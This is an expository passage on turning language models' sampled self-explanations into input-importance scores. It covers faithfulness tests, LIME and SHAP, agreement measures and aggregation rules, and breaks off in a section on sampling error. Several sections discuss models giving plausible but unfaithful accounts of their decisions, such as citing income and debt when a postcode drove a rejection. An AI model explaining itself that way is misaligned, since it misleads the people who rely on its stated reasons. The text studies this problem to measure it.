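# Sampled self-explanations as measures of input importance in language models

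## What self-explanations and importance scores are

A self-explanation is a language model's own statement of why it gave an answer. One common kind lists the parts of the input that the model says led to the answer, such as the words that made a film review negative or the lines of a résumé that counted against a candidate. The model often gives a different list when asked the same question again. Researchers can collect many lists and turn them into an importance score for each part of the input. Whether another round of asking would give the same scores is a separate question from whether the answer depends on the parts that score highly.

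Suppose a language model reads a loan application with four fields: income, debt, job tenure and postcode. It replies "approve" or "reject", and is then asked to name the two fields that mattered most to the decision. There are six possible pairs. The model might reject an application and name income and debt, then reject the same application on a second try and name debt and job tenure.

### Why the same question brings different explanations

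A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A sampling procedure picks one token, the program appends it, and the next step starts from the longer text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write the probability of a whole passage as the product of these steps:

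$$P(x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})$$

Temperature is the setting that controls how random each pick is. The model first gives every token $l$ a raw score $u_l$, and the sampling procedure converts the scores into probabilities with the temperature $t$ as a divisor:

$$p_l = \frac{\exp(u_l/t)}{\sum_{k} \exp(u_k/t)}$$

Suppose the model is about to name its first field, and only three tokens are in play. With made-up raw scores, the formula gives these probabilities:

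| Next token | Raw score | t = 0.5 | t = 1 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income | 2.0 | 72% | 57% | 47% |
| debt | 1.5 | 27% | 35% | 36% |
| postcode | 0.0 | 1% | 8% | 17% |

A low temperature favours the tokens that were already likely, which makes the output less diverse, as Holtzman and colleagues note. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the program takes the most probable token every time, and the same prompt always gives the same reply. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) used this setting throughout *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, which they believe to be the first rigorous study of model-written attributions.

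One word sampled early in a self-explanation can affect much of what follows. If the model samples "postcode" first, which has an 8 per cent chance, it then continues a text with postcode already at the top of the list, and is likely to go on to justify that choice.

Temperature 0 removes this source of variation, but rewording the request still changes the text that the model continues, and with it all the probabilities. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) ran several prompt variations because, when an explanation failed their test, they could not tell whether a different prompt or a different sample would have passed. A single reply at temperature 0 also doesn't show how much more probable the chosen answer was than the alternatives. In the table above, the model would still answer "income" if its lead were only one percentage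 point.

### Features and attributions

A feature is a unit of the input that can receive an importance score, such as a word, a sentence, a field in a record or a concept. Features need not be the units on which the model computes. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, distinguish the two. A text classifier may work on long vectors of numbers, while the explanation refers only to the presence or absence of words, because a person can read that. They also point out that some choices of features can't explain a model's behavior. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", scores for separate patches of the picture won't explain the label, since the tone is in all of them. Scores for separate fields have a milder version of the same problem when a loan model responds to the ratio of debt to income.

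An attribution is a set of scores for how much each feature contributed to an answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) writes an attribution for words as a vector $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the estimated importance of the $i$-th token to the prediction. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) describes scores ranging from binary marks of "important" or "not important" to a full map of graded values. The reply "income and debt" is a binary attribution, (1, 1, 0, 0), with the fields in the order given above. Some methods also give scores a sign. In a medical example from Ribeiro and colleagues, sneezing and headache count towards a prediction of flu, and "no fatigue" counts against it.

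Schuff and colleagues observe that people often read importance scores causally, expecting a change to a high-scoring feature to alter the model's behaviour more than a change to a low-scoring one. Under this reading, one can check an attribution by comparing stated importance with measured dependence. Stated importance is the importance that a model's self-explanations give to a feature, in one sample or combined over many. Measured dependence is how much the answer changes when someone removes or changes the feature.

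Self-explanations take other forms too. Madsen and colleagues also study counterfactuals, in which the model edits the input so that its own answer would change, and redactions, in which it blanks out the words that mattered. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) adds chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that a model writes on the way to an answer. In all of these, the same network produces both the answer and the explanation, whereas earlier work usually used a separate model or algorithm to explain the answer. Madsen and colleagues see a possible advantage in using the same weights for both, because the explanation could in principle draw on whatever produced the answer. They add that if the model imitates people well enough both in deciding and in explaining, its explanations will fit its decisions even without access to its own workings.

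### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers were conflating plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, with faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it has legal consequences and the judge has no reason to suspect it.

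In the loan case, a bank officer would give income and debt as reasons, so a reply that names them is plausible however the model reached its decision. If the model rejected the loan because of the postcode, the reply is unfaithful, but a reader can't tell this from its wording.

Testing whether explanations help people does not show whether they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Usefulness is therefore a third property, which Sun calls utility. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. They also exclude human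 labels of the correct answer, since a good method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

Self-explanations may match human judgment without accurately describing how the model reached its decision, and this gap is a practical concern. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) covers three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on two classification tasks. The passages the models picked out correlated highly with human assessments but did not necessarily describe the decision process fully or accurately. Agarwal and colleagues offer a reason to expect this gap: models learn from human writing and then from human ratings of their replies, and both kinds of training reward text that resembles human reasoning rather than an accurate report of what went on in the network.

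People's own assumptions also influence how they read an attribution, even a correct one. Schuff and colleagues showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences with randomly assigned importance scores marked in colour, and asked how important a given word had been to the model. Word length, sentence length and capitalisation affected the ratings, even though the colours showed the answer directly.

Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and there is nearly always an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and recommend asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

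A remaining question is what an explanation should be faithful to. The phrase "reasoning process" suggests the inner workings of the network, which most tests don't examine. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) therefore object, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, that existing tests measure only self-consistency, meaning whether the explanation and the answers fit together at the level of output. This is a fair objection, but a person whose application the model rejected mostly wants to know whether a different postcode would have changed the answer, and inputs and outputs are enough to determine that. Faithfulness in this more modest sense is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model's answer depends on. Mayne, Kang and colleagues take a related approach in a LessWrong forum post, judging a self-explanation by whether it helps people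 predict the model's behaviour on similar inputs.

### Scoring inputs from outside

Researchers had methods for scoring the importance of inputs long before models could explain their own outputs. Some use the model's internals, such as its gradients (how fast the output changes with tiny changes in the input) or its attention weights. Three well-known methods only require running the model on altered inputs.

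Occlusion removes one feature at a time and scores it by the change in the output. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered one part of an image at a time with a grey square and monitored the classifier. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) erased words from text and found that some scores were negative, meaning that the model did better without the word.

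LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, removes random sets of features from a single input and records the model's output for each altered version. It then fits a simple linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the importance scores.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperate. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their SHAP method on them. The score $\phi_i$ of feature $i$ is a weighted average, over every subset $S$ of the other features, of how much the output $f$ changes when $i$ joins the subset:

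$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, and the fraction is the chance that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of the features.

The Shapley formula uses many subsets of the input because removing one word at a time can miss the importance of redundant words. Suppose a review contains both "terrible" and "awful", and a classifier needs only one of them to call the review negative. Occlusion gives both words a score of zero, because removing either one leaves the other in place and the classification doesn't change. Under the Shapley formula, whichever word is added first changes the classification and the second has no further effect, so each word scores one half.

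These methods require repeated runs of the model. Occlusion needs one run per feature and one for the original input. An exact Shapley calculation needs a run for every subset of features: 16 for the four loan fields, and over a million for a text of 20 words. Practitioners therefore estimate Shapley values from a sample of subsets. LIME also relies on sampling, and Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered versions in one of their timings. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, lists the variability of this random sampling among LIME's drawbacks, so self-explanations are not the only source of unsteady scores. The notes also warn that a text with missing words is an unnatural input, on which a model may not behave as it normally does. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *Towards Transparent AI* that it is unclear how best to represent a missing feature in SHAP.

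The other obstacle is access, because many companies offer their models only as a service that takes in text and returns text. Users of such a service can't compute gradients, and often can't see the probabilities that occlusion compares. A user who sees only the word "reject" would have to repeat each altered query many times to detect a small change in its probability.

A self-explanation avoids most of this because it needs only one more request, or none if the model gives its reasons along with its answer. Huang and colleagues therefore say that self-explanations take much less computation to produce. Repeating the explanation adds requests, but their number doesn't grow with the number of features, so the saving is largest for long inputs. For four loan fields the saving is slight, and the outside methods are a realistic alternative.

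### From a single reply to a tested score

The procedure that turns self-explanations into importance scores has four steps.

1. Elicit. Give the model the application, record its decision, and ask for the two fields that mattered most. The request should fix the form of the reply, so that a program can read it.
2. Repeat. Send the same request many times at a temperature above 0, or reword it without changing its meaning. The degree to which the replies agree is their stability.
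3. Combine. Turn the lists into one number per field, in the simplest case the share of replies that name it. These numbers are the stated importance.
4. Test. Remove, mask or replace a field and ask for the decision again, a procedure known as ablation. The change in the decision, for which researchers have several formulas, is the measured dependence, to set beside the stated importance.

Madsen and colleagues insist that the test run in a new session, since a chat model with the earlier exchange still in its context may change its answer merely because it was just asked to. The decision is also sampled, so it may sometimes change even when the application hasn't, and a fair test has to allow for that.

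Steps two and three show whether the scores are repeatable, but only step four gives evidence about whether they are faithful. If every reply names income and debt, the scores are perfectly stable. This could happen even if the model's decisions depended on the applicant's postcode and its replies gave the usual reasons of loan officers, learned from human writing. Taking more samples reduces chance variation but doesn't correct an error that all the replies share.

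Disagreement is more informative. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many faithfulness tests assume a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. On that assumption, a method that gives different explanations for the same application and the same rejection is unfaithful, and they note that the assumption is better for disproving faithfulness than for proving it. However, a request for exactly two fields can produce harmless disagreement. If three fields carried about equal weight, different replies would name different pairs, and each pair would be a fair answer.

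## How explanations are elicited and how much they vary between samples

The wording of a request determines the form of the self-explanation, and the form limits what a researcher can compute from it. The table gives an invented reply about the rejected loan application in each of the five main formats.

| Format | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| A score for every field | income 0.8, debt 0.9, job tenure 0.3, postcode 0.0 |
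| A top-k list, with k = 2 | income, debt |
| A ranking from fixed names | 1. debt, 2. income, 3. job_tenure |
| A redacted input | the application with the income and debt figures blanked out |
| Free text | "The applicant owes too much for someone on this salary." |

### Request formats

When a model scores every feature of an input, the scores can be too coarse to rank the features fully. Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to score each word and punctuation mark of a film review from −1 to 1, to three decimal places. They requested the scores as a Python list after struggling to get a consistent layout. ChatGPT gave round numbers such as 0.5 and 0.75. An average sentence had 18.2 words but only 2.72 distinct scores when the model explained before answering, and 5.69 when it explained afterwards. Many words therefore had tied scores. When a test needed a full ranking, Huang and colleagues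 broke the ties at random, which added noise that did not come from the model.

Requests also differ in whether they tell the model how to work out importance. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, studied the task of deciding whether two records, such as two shop listings for a camera, describe the same thing. Their prompt defined the importance score but left the method open. They wanted to see what the model offers unaided, and argued that prescribing a method would instead test how well it follows a procedure. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, gave more guidance, telling the model to consider whether changing a feature would change the outcome and whether that feature alone would settle it.

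A top-k list requires less of the model than scoring every word, and it resembles the explanations that chat models give unprompted. Huang and colleagues worried that scoring every word was unnatural enough to make the explanations less faithful, so they also asked for only the most important words, about one in five. The choice of k depends on the purpose. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026), in which a language model explained the output of separate credit-risk models, used a top-four list to approximate the few reasons that lenders give in practice, and a full ranking as a stricter test. The drawback of a short list is that every unlisted feature gets a score of zero, whether the model would have ranked it just below the cutoff or last.

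Free-text explanations have to be matched to input fields, so a phrase like "someone on this salary" must be linked to the income field. Keyword rules, a human reader or a second language model can do the matching, but each makes mistakes. Pawar and colleagues instead gave the model a list of valid names and required it to choose from them. This prevents the model from naming anything outside the list. For example, a ranking of the four loan fields cannot express that debt was too high relative to income, as a free-text reply could.

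Madsen and colleagues asked the model to redact the important words from its input, which amounts to a binary attribution. Unlike a top-k list, this format leaves the number of important words to the model. Researchers can also use the redacted text as a test input without further editing.

### Explaining before or after the answer

An explanation can influence a model's answer only if the model writes the explanation first, because the answer then continues from the listed reasons. If the model answers first, the decision is already fixed when it writes the explanation, which may simply justify that decision.

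Huang and colleagues compared both orders on 100 film reviews, and also prompted ChatGPT without requesting an explanation. The figures are the percentages of reviews that ChatGPT classified correctly.

| Request | Explanation first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Score for every word | 85% | 88% |
| Top-k list | 80% | 83% |

Without any explanation, accuracy was 92 per cent. The difference between the two orders is three reviews, which could easily be chance, but the drop from 92 to 80 per cent is harder to attribute to chance. Accuracy also fell when the answer came first, before the model had written any explanation, so the instruction to explain in the prompt seems to have changed some answers by itself.

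Huang and colleagues treat one model under two prompts as two different models. An explanation obtained with one prompt applies to the answers given under that prompt. If a bank makes its decisions with a short prompt and later collects reasons with a longer one, the reasons may apply to slightly different decisions.

In one example, a review praises a film for its "wonderful portrait of a conflicted soldier". ChatGPT gave "conflicted" a score of −0.5 when it explained first and 0.8 when it answered first. The two scores may not be on the same scale. In another answer-first example, ChatGPT judged a review negative but gave no word a score below zero, so under that prompt it may have been scoring the strength of each word's influence and ignoring the direction.

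### Four sources of variation

When a model explains its decision on the same loan application twice, the explanations can differ because of token sampling, a changed decision, different words for the same feature, or a changed prompt. Only some of these differences show that the model gives inconsistent reasons for a decision.

Outputs often vary between runs even at temperature 0, where token sampling should cause no variation, probably because tiny rounding differences in the computation can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) used a language model as a judge to assign labels, then repeated the identical set-up at temperature 0. The labels agreed in 93 to 97 per cent of cases. A self-explanation is longer than a label, so there are more tokens at which two runs can start to differ.

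The answer may also change from one run to the next. If the model rejects the application once and approves it once, the two explanations should differ because they explain different decisions, so a fair measure of stability compares only explanations of the same answer. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo generally changed their answers between independent runs more often at higher temperatures. Average accuracy hardly changed at temperatures up to 1, so accuracy can stay stable even when many individual answers change.

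Some variation between samples comes from different words for the same feature. A program that compares strings will count "income", "salary" and "what the applicant earns" as three features, although they all refer to one field. This variation matters most in free-text explanations, and having the model use fixed feature names removes it.

Rewording a prompt can change explanations even when its meaning stays the same. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* measured this effect on a judge's labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Identical reruns had a kappa of 0.90 to 0.95. When the prompt was rewritten with an equivalent meaning, agreement with the original was 0.68 for one kind of label and 0.72 for the other. Replacing the label names with neutral codes, while keeping every definition word for word,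 lowered kappa to 0.57 and 0.55. The judge had evidently relied partly on the connotations of the names. Explanations may depend on feature names in the same way, so a field called "postcode" could get a different importance from an identical field called "F4".

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, argues that researchers should treat sensitivity to the prompt as a separate source of variation. The model's decision may also be sensitive to the prompt. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), a study of counterfactual self-explanations, generated 50 rewordings of its income-prediction task to check whether Llama 3.3 70B made consistent predictions. If a model approves an application under one wording and rejects it under another, its explanations under the two wordings are not about the same decision.

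Researchers can separate the four sources of variation by changing one thing at a time. They isolate token sampling by sending the same prompt many times, requiring fixed names for the inputs, and grouping the replies by answer before comparing them. They isolate the effect of the prompt by sampling several replies to each wording and checking whether replies to different wordings disagree more than replies to the same one. With only one reply per wording, they can't tell the effect of the prompt from that of token sampling.

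### Measures of agreement

For lists without an order, the usual measure is the Jaccard overlap. It divides the number of features that two lists share by the number of features that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose a researcher asks for the two most important loan fields ten times, and the model rejects the application every time. Eight replies name income and debt, and two name income and tenure. Ten replies make 45 pairs. In 28 pairs both lists are "income and debt", and in one pair both are "income and tenure", so 29 pairs have an overlap of 1. The other 16 pairs share income out of three fields named, which gives an overlap of 1/3. The mean is

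$$\bar J = \frac{29 \times 1 + 16 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{45} \approx 0.76$$

A mean overlap of 0.76 is more impressive when the model has many features to choose from, because random lists would overlap less. Two random pairs drawn from four fields have an expected overlap of about 0.39, compared with only about 0.11 for two random lists of three features drawn from 18.

Jaccard overlap ignores order, so rankings need other measures. The Spearman correlation depends on how far each feature moves between two rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$, and there are $n$ features without ties, then

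$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The Kendall correlation looks at pairs of features. It counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, $C$, and the pairs that they put in opposite orders, $D$:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Spearman's $\rho$ and Kendall's $\tau$ both run from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, and average 0 for unrelated rankings. Suppose one reply ranks the fields as income, debt, tenure, postcode, and another swaps debt and tenure. Two fields have each moved by one place, so $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. Five of the six pairs keep their order, so $\tau = 4/6 \approx 0.67$. The coefficients are not interchangeable, since they give different values for the same swap. Kendall's is easier to interpret because $(1+\tau)/2$ is the share of pairs in the same order.

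Rank correlations are crude for short lists. With three features, Spearman's coefficient can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Rank correlations also require both rankings to contain the same features, so researchers comparing top-three lists with different members must either drop the unshared features or assign them a rank. Tied scores, which are common in self-explanations, require corrected formulas.

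Kendall's W summarises many rankings in one number. With $m$ rankings of $n$ features, let $R_i$ be the sum of the ranks that feature $i$ receives and $\bar R$ the average of these sums. Without ties,

$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

If all the rankings agree, the rank sums are as far apart as possible and W is 1. If the rankings are unrelated, the features have similar rank sums and W is close to 0. Suppose a third reply repeats the first ranking of the loan fields. The rank sums are then 3 for income, 7 for debt, 8 for tenure and 12 for postcode, and W is about 0.91. The average Spearman correlation between pairs of rankings equals $(mW-1)/(m-1)$. With 100 rankings, this average is almost the same as W, so a W of 0.25 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.24.

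### Agreement across prompts

Pawar and colleagues compared 13 prompt formats on two tasks before their main experiments. In one task, the model recommended one of 13 financial advisers to a client described by 18 fields. In the other, it rated the risk of a message sent to a chatbot, with eight possible risk categories as the features. Each format asked for the three most influential features in order. Twelve formats let the model name features in its own words and differed in numbering, the tone of the instruction and the layout of the reply. Three of these also told the model that its explanations would be evaluated. The thirteenth required names from a fixed list.

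One study measured positional instability, the share of the three positions at which the text changes when the same input is given to the model again. Compared with an otherwise matching free-wording prompt, the fixed-name prompt cut mean instability from 0.929 to 0.235 for adviser recommendation and from 0.858 to 0.240 for risk rating. On average, about 0.7 of the three positions changed per repeat with fixed names, compared with 2.6 to 2.8 with free wording.

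Much of this drop may come from how changes are counted. Under free wording, "annual income" followed by "salary level" counts as a change, which a fixed list of names prevents. A fixed list may also make the model's choices steadier, but the two figures don't show how much each effect contributes. Mapping the free-text names to fields before comparing them could separate the two effects.

Paraphrase can't explain the remaining 0.235, but this figure may still overstate how often the model selects different features. If a second reply names the same three features but swaps the first two, two of the three positions change while the Jaccard overlap stays at 1. One such swap in about 35 per cent of repeats would produce the whole 0.235. Pawar and colleagues used fixed names for the rest of their work because these made the features easier to identify and alter. In later interventions, they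 found only partial agreement between the named features and the model's behaviour.

Teofili and colleagues tested agreement between three prompts, using three models and ten datasets at temperature 0. The zero-shot prompt only described the task, the chain-of-thought prompt asked for intermediate reasoning steps, and the third prompt included ten solved examples with explanations. For every pair of records, they ranked the fields by the model's scores under each prompt and computed the Kendall correlation between the rankings. The averages over the datasets were as follows.

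| Model | Zero-shot and chain-of-thought | Zero-shot and examples | Chain-of-thought and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Claude-4.6-Sonnet | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

A correlation of 0.66 means that the rankings from two prompts have 83 per cent of the pairs of fields in the same order. At 0.3 the share is 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Agreement was lowest on an artificial dataset with 105 text fields per record, where no model exceeded 0.24. The number of fields doesn't fully explain low agreement, since ChatGPT-5 reached only 0.42 for one pair of prompts on a dataset with three fields.

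These prompts differ in more than wording. One makes the model reason at length before it answers, and another supplies sample explanations. If the prompts lead the model to decide in different ways, faithful explanations would differ too. Some record pairs may also have received different answers under different prompts. The correlations therefore show how much a user's choice of prompt affects the ranking, which is a harsher test than rewording the prompt would be. Leftover randomness at temperature 0 probably explains little of the gap, because Teofili and colleagues ran everything five times and their summary figures varied by less than 5 per cent.

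The size of the features made an even bigger difference. Teofili and colleagues also asked for a score for each word, averaged these scores within each field, and compared the averages with the model's scores for whole fields. The average correlations they report are close to zero, between 0.02 and 0.09. A model might give the "title" field the top score but give the words in it low scores. At least one of these attributions must then be wrong about how much the title mattered, unless the title matters only as a whole.

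### Agreement across repeated requests

Repeating the same request many times shows sampling variation more directly. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*. They wanted to predict people's survey answers by giving a language model a short description of each person. To choose what to include in the descriptions, they asked six models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, which other survey items would be most useful for predicting the answer to a given question. They ran each request 100 times, or 30 times for the two largest models.

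In the first method, the model scored each item from 0 to 100, one item per request. Fröhling and colleagues turned the scores from each run into a ranking and computed Kendall's W, corrected for ties. Each model's mean W was between 0.25 and 0.5, which they describe as weak to moderate agreement. The surveys had between 207 and 582 items, so most of each ranking consists of items that hardly matter, and W gives their order as much weight as the order at the top. W can therefore be low even if the top items stay fairly stable across runs. Because the models scored items in separate requests, they also couldn't compare items to keep their scores consistent.

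The second method showed the model the whole list and asked for the five most important items. Larger models chose more consistently. On average, the most frequently chosen item appeared in about 15 per cent of runs for the two smallest models and about 57 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B, which consistently chose the same five items for some questions. Fröhling and colleagues shuffled the list between runs, so the variation between runs reflects both token sampling and the order of the items.

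In both methods, the model judged which items would be useful for predicting survey responses in general. It did this before predicting anything, so it was not explaining its own answer. The study shows that such judgements can vary a great deal from run to run, but explanations of a particular decision could vary less, because the prompt contains the decision and the details of the case.

Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, came closer to that situation. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters to predict whether a truck trip would trigger a forward-collision warning, using ten variables such as the variation in the truck's speed. In a separate prompt, they gave the model trips already labelled high-risk and asked for the key variables. They measured a variable's importance by counting the high-risk trips for which the model named it. They repeated this ten times at each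 of several temperatures between 0.01 and 1.0.

At temperature 1.0, the counts for some variables overlapped, including those for the top two, so their order could change between runs. The rankings became steadier as the temperature fell, but the model also named fewer distinct variables, so Hu and colleagues chose 0.5 as a compromise. Below 0.6, the rankings were more consistent than those from ten runs of a random forest, a standard statistical model that also involves chance.

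In *LIFT*, the totals over many trips were steady between runs, but the explanation for a single trip could have changed every time, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* likewise found minimal difference in its aggregate results at temperature 1.0, but this does not show how much individual explanations changed. The *LIFT* prompt also contained a fixed summary of published research on each variable, which may have made the replies more alike.

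Hu and colleagues gave the model a label to explain, which could differ from its own prediction. The two usually matched for the fine-tuned model, which had correctly identified 95 per cent of the high-risk trips. The original model had identified only 2 per cent, so its explanations for these trips almost always justified a label it would not have predicted. Without the research summary, in most runs it named the same two variables for every high-risk trip. Those explanations were almost perfectly stable but did not reflect differences between trips.

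## Combining sampled explanations into importance scores

Ten explanations of the same rejected loan application can name different fields, so getting a single score for each field requires combining them. The researcher first puts the same application and the decision "reject" in every request. Each of the $m$ explanations comes from a new session, because if earlier replies were in the model's context, it might repeat them, and the replies would then carry less information than independent ones. The researcher then matches each explanation to the fields and applies a consistent rule to replies that fit no field, such as leaving them out and reporting their number.

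The combined score describes a single decision, unlike the counts over many truck trips that Hu and colleagues used.

### Mention frequency, mean score and mean rank

Mention frequency is the share of replies that name a feature. Let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if reply $j$ names feature $i$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$f_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} z_{ij}$$

In the loan example, eight replies name income and debt, and two name income and tenure. The frequencies are 1.0 for income, 0.8 for debt, 0.2 for tenure and 0 for postcode. A frequency measures how often the model names a field, not how much weight the model gives it, so a field that every reply mentions as a minor factor would also have a frequency of 1.0.

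If the model must name exactly $k$ features, the frequencies always add up to $k$, here 2. This distorts the scores when the true number of important fields isn't $k$. If the decision depended on income alone, the model would still have to name a second field, which would raise that field's score. If three fields mattered equally, each would score 0.67 if the model chose evenly among the three possible pairs. If it always chose the same pair, two fields would score 1.0 and the third 0, so variation between samples is useful here because it reveals the tie. Letting the model decide how many features to name means it no longer has to name unimportant ones, but a reply that lists every field then raises all the frequencies equally.

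The mean score is the average of the numbers that the model assigns to a feature. Calculating it requires deciding how to treat omitted features, because models leave some out even when told to score them all. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023) asked for each word of a maths question to be scored, with the scores adding up to 100. In their example, Jake has 17 peaches, 11 fewer than Steven, and the question is how many Steven has. The sample reply gives 20 points to "Jake", 20 to "Steven" and 60 to "peaches", but no score to 17 or 11, although the answer, 28, is their sum.

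When the listed words must share 100 points, zero is a natural score for omitted words because no points are left for them. Without a fixed total, an omission could mean that the feature was unimportant or that the model overlooked it, and the way omissions are scored can reverse the order of two features. Suppose that, across ten replies, debt gets 0.7 in each of the eight that name it, and tenure gets 0.9 in each of the two that name it. If omissions count as zero, the means are 0.56 for debt and 0.18 for tenure. If each average covers only the replies that name the feature, tenure scores 0.9 and debt 0.7, even though eight of the ten replies omit tenure.

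Signed scores also require a choice between averaging the raw values and averaging their absolute values. If a word's score is −0.5 in one reply and 0.8 in another, the raw mean is 0.15, which makes the word look unimportant even though it was rated important in both replies. The mean of the absolute values is 0.65, but it loses the direction of the effect.

Rankings avoid the problem of replies that use the scale differently. The usual rule is the Borda count, a voting method that Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, applied to ranked answers. With $n$ features, the top feature in a reply gets $n$ points, the next gets $n-1$, and the last gets 1. If $r_{ij}$ is the rank of feature $i$ in reply $j$, its total is

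$$B_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m} (n - r_{ij} + 1)$$

The mean rank is $n + 1 - B_i/m$, so mean ranks and Borda counts always produce the same order.

A top-k list leaves the ranks of the omitted features open. They can share the leftover points equally, or get none. Suppose that five of the loan replies list debt before income, three list income before debt, and two list income before tenure. The rules then give these scores:

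| Field | Mention frequency | Mean points, leftovers shared | Mean points, omitted fields get 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| income | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| debt | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| tenure | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| postcode | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

The order is the same in all three columns, but the gaps differ. When omitted fields split the remaining points, postcode scores close to tenure even though it is never mentioned. Wang and colleagues also tested reciprocal ranks, which give 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. This rule handles omissions in long lists well, because a low-ranked feature would have received almost nothing anyway. For short forced lists, mention frequency is the safest choice, since it doesn't require guessing how the model would have ranked the fields it left out.

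### Why the answer must stay fixed

A score pooled from explanations of different answers may not fit any of those answers. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 100 times which of two candidates was better qualified for a nursing job. It chose candidate A, a 54-year-old man, in 26 per cent of replies and candidate B, a 26-year-old woman, in 74 per cent. Overall, 62 per cent of the explanations cited age. The share among replies for B could therefore be anywhere from 49 per cent, if every reply for A cited age, to 84 per cent, if none did. A pooled frequency can also change merely because the model chooses A more often, even if it explains each choice as before.

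One remedy is to write the answer into the prompt. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, recorded a model's answer to each multiple-choice question and then sampled five explanations of that answer at temperature 0.7. Tanneru and colleagues instead had the model both answer and explain in every sample. With their procedure, a researcher who wants explanations of a rejection has to discard the approvals. If the model rejects an application 70 per cent of the time, 100 requests provide about 70 usable explanations, but the researcher can also see how often the model gives each answer.

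The two procedures can also lead to different scores, depending on the order in which the model writes. When the answer comes first, they are equivalent as long as the text before the explanation is identical, because the model continues from the same input and answer in both cases. When the explanation $e$ comes first, it helps to determine the answer. Keeping only the rejections of an application $x$ then favours explanations that tend to lead to rejection:

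$$P(e \mid x, \text{reject}) = \frac{P(e \mid x)\,P(\text{reject} \mid x, e)}{P(\text{reject} \mid x)}$$

Suppose half of the explanations focus on debt and half on income, and the model then rejects the application after 90 per cent of the debt explanations and 50 per cent of the income ones. Debt explanations then make up 64 per cent of those that end in rejection. A model that must justify a rejection it has already been shown may mention debt at a different rate.

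Fixing the answer in the prompt is also risky, because it may be one the model would hardly ever give. Sampling several answers first and fixing the most common one avoids this.

### Sampling error

A frequency from ten replies is an estimate of the frequency that an endless series of replies would give. For independent replies, its standard error is

$$\text{SE}(f_i) = \sqrt{\frac{f_i(1-f_i)}{m}}$$

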